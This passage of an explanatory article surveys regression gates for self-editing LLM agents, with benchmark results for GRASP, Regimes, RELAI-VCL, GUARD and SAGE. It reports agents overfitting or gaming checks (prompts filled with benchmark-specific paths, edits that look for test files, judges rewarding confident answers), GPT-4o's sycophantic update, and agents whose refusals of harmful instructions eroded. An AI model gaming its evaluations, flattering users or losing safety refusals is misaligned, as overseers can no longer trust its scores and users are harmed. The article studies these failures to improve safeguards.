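Moll and colleagues tested GRASP mainly on MedAgentBench, a benchmark with 300 tasks of ten types. An agent looks up patient records on a test server, checks medication orders and submits new entries, and a program marks the results as right or wrong. The researchers set two task types aside and split the other eight into 96 tasks for learning, 80 for choosing the best version of the skill library and 64 for the final test. The agent went through the learning tasks five times in batches of 48, so each run had ten batches.

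With the open model gpt-oss-120b, the agent passed 40.6% of the test tasks without skills and 88.8% with GRASP, averaged over five runs. Four other models gained between 17.2 and 40.3 points. On the two task types the agent had never practised, gpt-oss-120b's pass rate rose from 8.7% to 56.3%. The best of five competing methods reached 67.8% on familiar types and 31.3% on new ones.

Moll and colleagues then removed parts of the system, using gpt-oss-120b and three runs per variant:

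| Version of GRASP | Test accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.8 | 5.8 |
| No hard limit on regressions | 81.8 | 1.8 |
| Probe set without previously passing cases | 80.2 | 13.7 |
| Skills can be added but not changed or removed | 80.2 | 9.4 |
| Probe set run, but the model picks the edit without seeing the results | 70.8 | 14.0 |
| Probe set run, but the edit picked at random | 67.2 | 10.2 |
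| No gate, up to four edits per batch | 63.5 | 3.9 |
| No gate, one edit per batch | 40.1 | 11.3 |

Without the gate and with one edit per batch, the agent did no better than with no skills. With up to four edits per batch, the gate raised the score by 25.3 points, about seven times the standard error estimated from the variation between runs. Extra computation does not explain the gain, because the two versions that ran the probe set but ignored the results scored much closer to the ungated versions.

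The benefit of the hard limit on regressions is less certain. The seven-point difference amounts to four or five of the 64 test tasks, and its standard error is about three points. All the runs used the same 64 tasks, so the standard error doesn't account for variation from the choice of tasks. The scores are averages, so we can't tell from them how many tasks the agent could do before learning but not afterwards.

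The gains were smaller where tasks had less in common or the agent failed for other reasons. Success rose from 23.3% to 51.7% in a simulated home, but only from 48.6% to 49.5% on general operating-system tasks. On a second version of MedAgentBench, GPT-4.1 scored 70.5% without skills and 70.3% with them. It often failed there because it used up its eight permitted actions on long lists of search results, and none of the methods prevented this.

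### The same gate on other methods

Moll and colleagues also gave GRASP's gate to the five rival methods. Two of these write correction notes, one keeps a list of up to 20 rules (ExpeL), one retrieves memories of past cases (Evo-MedAgent), and one extracts skills from successful runs (SkillX). Each method proposed updates at its usual rate, and GRASP proposed one edit per batch:

| Method | Familiar types, no gate (%) | Familiar types, gate (%) | New types, no gate (%) | New types, gate (%) |
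|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes after each failed task | 41.2 | 45.6 | 16.7 | 17.3 |
| Notes after each batch | 34.4 | 49.4 | 13.0 | 13.7 |
| ExpeL | 49.1 | 52.2 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| SkillX | 53.1 | 57.5 | 21.3 | 20.0 |
| Evo-MedAgent | 67.8 | 69.4 | 31.3 | 30.7 |
| GRASP | 40.1 | 73.4 | 27.2 | 50.9 |

The gate helped every method on familiar task types, though several of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. On new types it helped only GRASP. Even with selection among four candidates, the other methods scored below GRASP, and the best of them reached 62.2% on familiar types and 26.1% on new ones.

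Moll and colleagues conclude that a gate needs a small library whose entries the agent can change and remove. Their results only partly support this, because GRASP still scored 80.2% on familiar task types, far above any rival with a gate, when it could add skills but not change or remove them. The way GRASP writes its skills probably matters too. A gate can only select from the candidates it receives, so if each one is a note about a single past failure, even the best may be useless for a new kind of task. The experiment used one model and one benchmark.

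### What the gate costs

GRASP's gate makes 411 model calls per batch. Each test covers the current library and an average of 3.68 candidates, on 36 cases that take 2.44 calls each:

$$36 \times (1 + 3.68) \times 2.44 \approx 411$$

A whole GRASP batch takes 534 calls, and the gate accounts for 77% of them. The simplest competing method takes 145. Over ten batches GRASP makes about 5,300 calls, which is manageable on a test server but could be slow or expensive if every case has to run on a live hospital system.

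GRASP's short prompts offset some of the cost of running the gate. Its finished library averages five skills and 5,600 tokens, while four of the five rivals add between 34,500 and 53,100 tokens to the prompt. The developer saves on those tokens at every use, whereas the gate runs only once per update.

Increasing the probe set from 36 to 72 cases did not help. Accuracy was 82.3% with 16 cases, 88.8% with 36 and 86.5% with 72, and the last two are within noise of each other. Although 18 passing cases can't rule out a regression rate of 15%, as calculated earlier, a small probe set was enough for GRASP because it started from a low score and found large improvements. Half of the accepted edits gained at least three cases more than the rule required, which a small probe set can detect. Such a set is much less useful for a system that already works well.

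### Gains that shrink on new cases

Regimes started from such a system. Nakajima tested it on LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories. The agent already answered 71% to 78% of the questions in the held-out samples correctly. In most of its failures, the prompt contained the right passages but the model answered wrongly. A fixed program sorted the failures on 50 questions by cause, a language model wrote repairs, and the gate tested the repairs on held-out questions.

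In one early run, accuracy on the 50 repair questions rose from 70% to 88%, but accuracy on the held-out questions rose by only four points. Most of the gain was specific to the questions that had prompted the repairs. The four-point gain may itself be noise, since Nakajima estimates that scores vary by two to four points without any real change.

He then ran the loop five more times, each with a fresh draw of 50 repair questions and 100 held-out ones:

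| Run | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Answers fixed | Answers broken | Repairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 82 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 77 | 83 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 71 | 76 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 78 | 88 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 78 | 79 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The first four runs fixed many more answers than they broke. The true gains are probably a little smaller than those in the table, because the 100 questions used to decide which repairs to accept were also used to compute the final scores. Nakajima proposes a third set of questions that is not used for the repairs or the gate. The five samples also overlap, since they all come from the same 500 questions.

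The results provide little evidence about the held-out gate, because only 16 of the 44 proposed repairs reached it and it rejected only two. The other 28 failed earlier checks, nearly all because they did not help enough on the repair questions.

The fifth run shows why so few repairs failed the gate. The gate accepted any repair that did not lower the held-out score, so a repair with no effect had a good chance of passing. Five of the six accepted repairs changed the prompt, and Nakajima gives their gains as 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 points. He describes each as a gain over the previous version, but gains of seven and nine points would not have left accuracy near 79%, where he says it stayed. He may instead have measured each gain from the original system, since the last figure equals the change over the whole run. Under either reading, the system was hardly better after six accepted repairs than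 at the start.

Nakajima suggests requiring a gain of about two points and stopping once the gains level off. On 100 questions, the two-point threshold is still weak. If a repair brings no real gain but switches ten answers between right and wrong, about as many as in these runs, it passes the zero threshold 62% of the time and the two-point threshold 38% of the time.

### Two rounds of learning on Terminal-Bench

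Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi of RELAI tested whether an agent can keep improving as new tasks arrive. They compared their own product, RELAI-VCL, with GEPA and Meta Harness on hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent operates a computer by typing commands. GEPA uses a language model to review past runs and rewrite the prompt, while Meta Harness uses a coding agent to edit the control code. RELAI-VCL can edit both, along with tools, memory and skills, and rejects any edit that breaks tasks the agent could already do.

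All three started from the same GPT-5.5 agent and had 200 trial runs to improve it on 12 tasks. Wang and colleagues tested the results on those tasks and on a larger set that added ten new ones. Each method then had another 200 runs to improve its agent on all 22. They tried every task twice, so the percentages they report come from these numbers of successful trials:

| Method | 12 tasks, after round one (of 24) | 22 tasks, after round one (of 44) | 22 tasks, after round two (of 44) | Average of the three pass rates |
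|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 15 | 25 | 25 | 58.7% |
| GEPA | 17 | 24 | 32 | 66.0% |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 30 | 26 | 64.6% |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 32 | 34 | 76.4% |

RELAI-VCL led at every stage, but its final lead over GEPA was two trials. Wang and colleagues report that GEPA transferred negatively to the larger set, meaning it passed one fewer trial than the original agent. More than half of RELAI-VCL's lead in the average comes from the middle stage, where it passed eight more trials than GEPA.

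That stage mixes old tasks with new ones. The paper reports that RELAI-VCL passed 65% of trials on the ten new tasks, or 13 of 20, which equals 32 minus 19. The same subtraction gives 14 for Meta Harness, 10 for the original agent and 7 for GEPA. Meta Harness therefore did at least as well as RELAI-VCL on unseen tasks, without any rule against regressions.

GEPA's prompt is better evidence of overfitting than its score. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, and much of the new text consists of lessons for particular benchmark tasks, with exact file paths. RELAI-VCL's changes are more general, but some make the agent look for the benchmark's test files and run checks before it finishes. This could help on any project that comes with tests, but not on requests without them.

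The comparison can't isolate the effect of rejecting regressions, because the methods also differ in what they may edit, and Wang and colleagues did not test RELAI-VCL without its rule. One result from Meta Harness does support using a gate. All the candidates in its second round scored worse than the existing agent, yet it ended with one of them and fell from 30 successful trials to 26. If it had kept the existing agent, its average would have been 67.7% instead of 64.6%.

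### Behaviour that no case covers

A gate can detect a regression only in behaviour that its cases test. On two types of task in the second version of MedAgentBench that it had not practised, DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 83.6% of tasks without skills and 67.0% with the skill library that GRASP's gate had approved. The gate had no cases of those types, so it could not detect a loss on them. The results also varied widely between runs.

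Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line added to the system prompt in April 2026 to make the coding agent less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Weeks of tests before release found no regression. After users complained about quality, Anthropic removed prompt lines one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after release.

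A second fault in the same product lasted longer, and Anthropic fixed it after 15 days. To save computation, a change to the control code was meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete that reasoning at every later turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had made its choices. The change had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test, but none of them caught the bug, which appeared only in sessions that had been left idle.

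A gate that counts completed tasks can easily miss safety regressions because its tests need not include requests the agent should refuse. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a coding agent before and after it accumulated memories of its own experience. The refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) examines how harmless tasks can also be affected when an agent saves a procedure with an unsafe step from one task and retrieves it for a similar task that doesn't need that step.

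The repairs accepted in Regimes could also make the model invent answers when the retrieved text contains none, because they tell it to trust that text and not to reply that it can't find the answer. The run Nakajima examined most closely included six held-out questions with no answer in the text, and the model got all six right both before and after the repairs. With only six questions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 39% (at 95% confidence).

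The first remedy is to add cases for the missing behaviour and give them their own limit, so that gains elsewhere can't offset a loss of safety. *Self-Harness* (2026) also accepts edits only if pass rates do not fall, but acknowledges that higher-stakes changes need a stronger gate.

No developer can list every behaviour in advance, so a staged release is a useful second check. Suppose an update breaks one request in a thousand. A random probe set of 200 cases has only an 18% chance of containing such a request. If the developer first routes 10,000 real requests to the update, about ten will fail, while other users stay on the old version. The developer still has to notice those failures, and Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

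A staged release can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o's weights made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the usual tests looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but no release test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update. After rolling it back, the company said that it was adding such tests to its release process and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. It also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

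Rollback limits the damage from regressions that get past the gate. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which took effect much faster than replacing the model, and then spent about 24 hours restoring the old version of the model. Text updates are simpler to roll back. GRASP, for instance, stores each skill as a file with a version number and a record of why the gate accepted it. But restoring a file does not undo actions the agent has already taken, such as ordering the wrong medication or booking a flight.

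### Tasks without a reliable checker

The gates in these experiments depend on checking whether each answer is right. Programs can check a database entry, but not whether a letter to a patient is clear and kind. Wang and colleagues point out that a developer may have only a record of one failure, with no way to repeat it or to test whether a proposed repair works.

When a language model scores an agent's answers, the agent may learn to raise its scores without doing the task better. Regimes used such a judge. Nakajima notes that some of its apparent gains may come from the judge giving confident answers higher scores, because the repairs discouraged hedging. People would have to grade a sample of the changed answers to find out.

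*GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the judgement into smaller parts. Before the agent starts a task, a model turns the instructions into a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, such as whether a message went to the right recipient. Ordinary code checks some requirements in a copy of the environment, and a language model checks the rest from the record of the agent's actions. The gate then compares how many requirements each version meets.

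Checking each requirement separately is easier than grading the whole task, and it identifies which requirement an edit broke. In tests on four changing streams of tasks, Zhang and colleagues report no forgetting after the agent moved on. However, their mathematical guarantee applies to the system's own checklist scores on the cases it tested. If the checklist leaves out a requirement, or the model marks it wrongly, a harmful edit can still pass. Where mistakes would be serious, the developer would need people to check some of the model's judgements or approve the edits.

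### Overfitting to the probe set

An agent that keeps adapting to the same cases can improve on them without improving on others, as GEPA's task-specific lessons illustrate. GRASP reduces this problem by testing each edit on cases outside the batch that led to it. But it makes five passes through only 96 learning tasks, so the same cases must come up again.

The model that writes the skills can see the expected answers to the learning tasks and could have copied them, so Moll and colleagues searched 106 finished libraries for memorised answers. They found 30 specific values from the learning tasks, all inside worked examples, and no answers from the test sets in any instruction. The large gains on new task types also suggest that the skills contain more than stored answers.

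The available remedy is to test on fresh cases. A developer can reserve one set for a final test, without using it during editing, and regularly replace part of the probe set with recent user requests. But old cases for rare but important tasks should stay, because recent traffic may not include them. For example, the travel agent that deleted its ski-equipment skill in August would have passed a test built from summer requests.

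### Useful updates that a strict bound blocks

All five final versions in the Regimes table broke at least one answer. If each had been submitted as a single update, a rule that allows no broken answers would have rejected all five, including the one that fixed 11 answers and broke one.

Strictness did not have this drawback in every experiment. GRASP scored higher with its hard limit than without it. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report a similar result on five benchmarks and four models in *SAGE: A Statistical Acceptance Gate for Self-Evolving Agents*. They took an existing method for editing an agent's skill document and changed only its gate. The original gate accepted any edit that raised the average score. The new one also limits the share of solved cases an edit may break, can give each broken case more weight than a newly solved one, and requires a statistical test on the cases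 whose results changed.

Edits accepted by the original gate broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the cases the agent could already solve. With the stricter gate, that share fell in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark and was unchanged in the other. The final scores are more convincing evidence, because the gate directly limits broken cases. They were higher in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average. Counting broken cases separately accounted for 6.2 of those points and the statistical test for the other 2.5. One explanation is that an agent builds on its earlier edits, so accepting a harmful one also makes later progress harder. Wang, Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter gate can still reject edits that bring small real gains. For example, an edit that fixes five cases and breaks three does not pass its test.

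On one benchmark, GUARD stopped accepting edits at the later stages because none passed its gate, so what the agent had learned earlier neither helped nor harmed it on later tasks. The agent kept its earlier learning but added nothing to it during those stages.

When an edit causes regressions, it is often best to narrow the edit instead of loosening the bound. In one of the Regimes runs, a repair instructed the model to use the most recent value for any question labelled as about updated facts. This helped when a fact had changed, but it made the model fail a question about how many times someone had worn a pair of shoes, which required adding up several occasions. The repair should have applied only when a later statement replaced an earlier one. GRASP requests a narrower version of an edit that causes regressions, and GUARD adds conditions to the rules responsible.

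If no narrower version works, a person can review the broken cases and decide whether the gain is worth the loss. In the Regimes runs, the reviewer would have had to read one to six answers per final version. The developer should decide beforehand which kinds of loss a reviewer may approve, and safety failures should not be among them.

### Corrections that count as regressions

A correct update counts as a regression if the probe set still lists the old answer as correct, as in the earlier example of a new president.

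Under GRASP's rule, a few such cases can block a good update. Suppose two of the 18 previously passing cases have outdated answers, and the candidate handles both correctly while also fixing ten failing cases. The candidate fails those two cases when scored against the old answers, while the incumbent passes all 18, so the gate rejects the candidate. Once the developer corrects the two answers and reruns both versions, the incumbent fails the two cases and the candidate passes all 18, so the gate accepts the candidate.

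The expected answer in a test case may also have been wrong from the start. The thesis on prompt-based agents described earlier found faults in all 74 often-failed benchmark tasks it examined. If an agent has learned to give a wrong answer that is marked as correct in a test case, the gate will reject any edit that fixes the mistake.

The developer should therefore update the expected answers whenever a policy or fact changes, before testing any candidate. If the developer notices a doubtful answer only because a candidate failed that case, someone who did not write the edit should check the answer against the current policy or another outside source. Any correction must then apply to both versions and all later tests. Ignoring the failure would let this candidate through but leave the wrong answer in place to block the next one.
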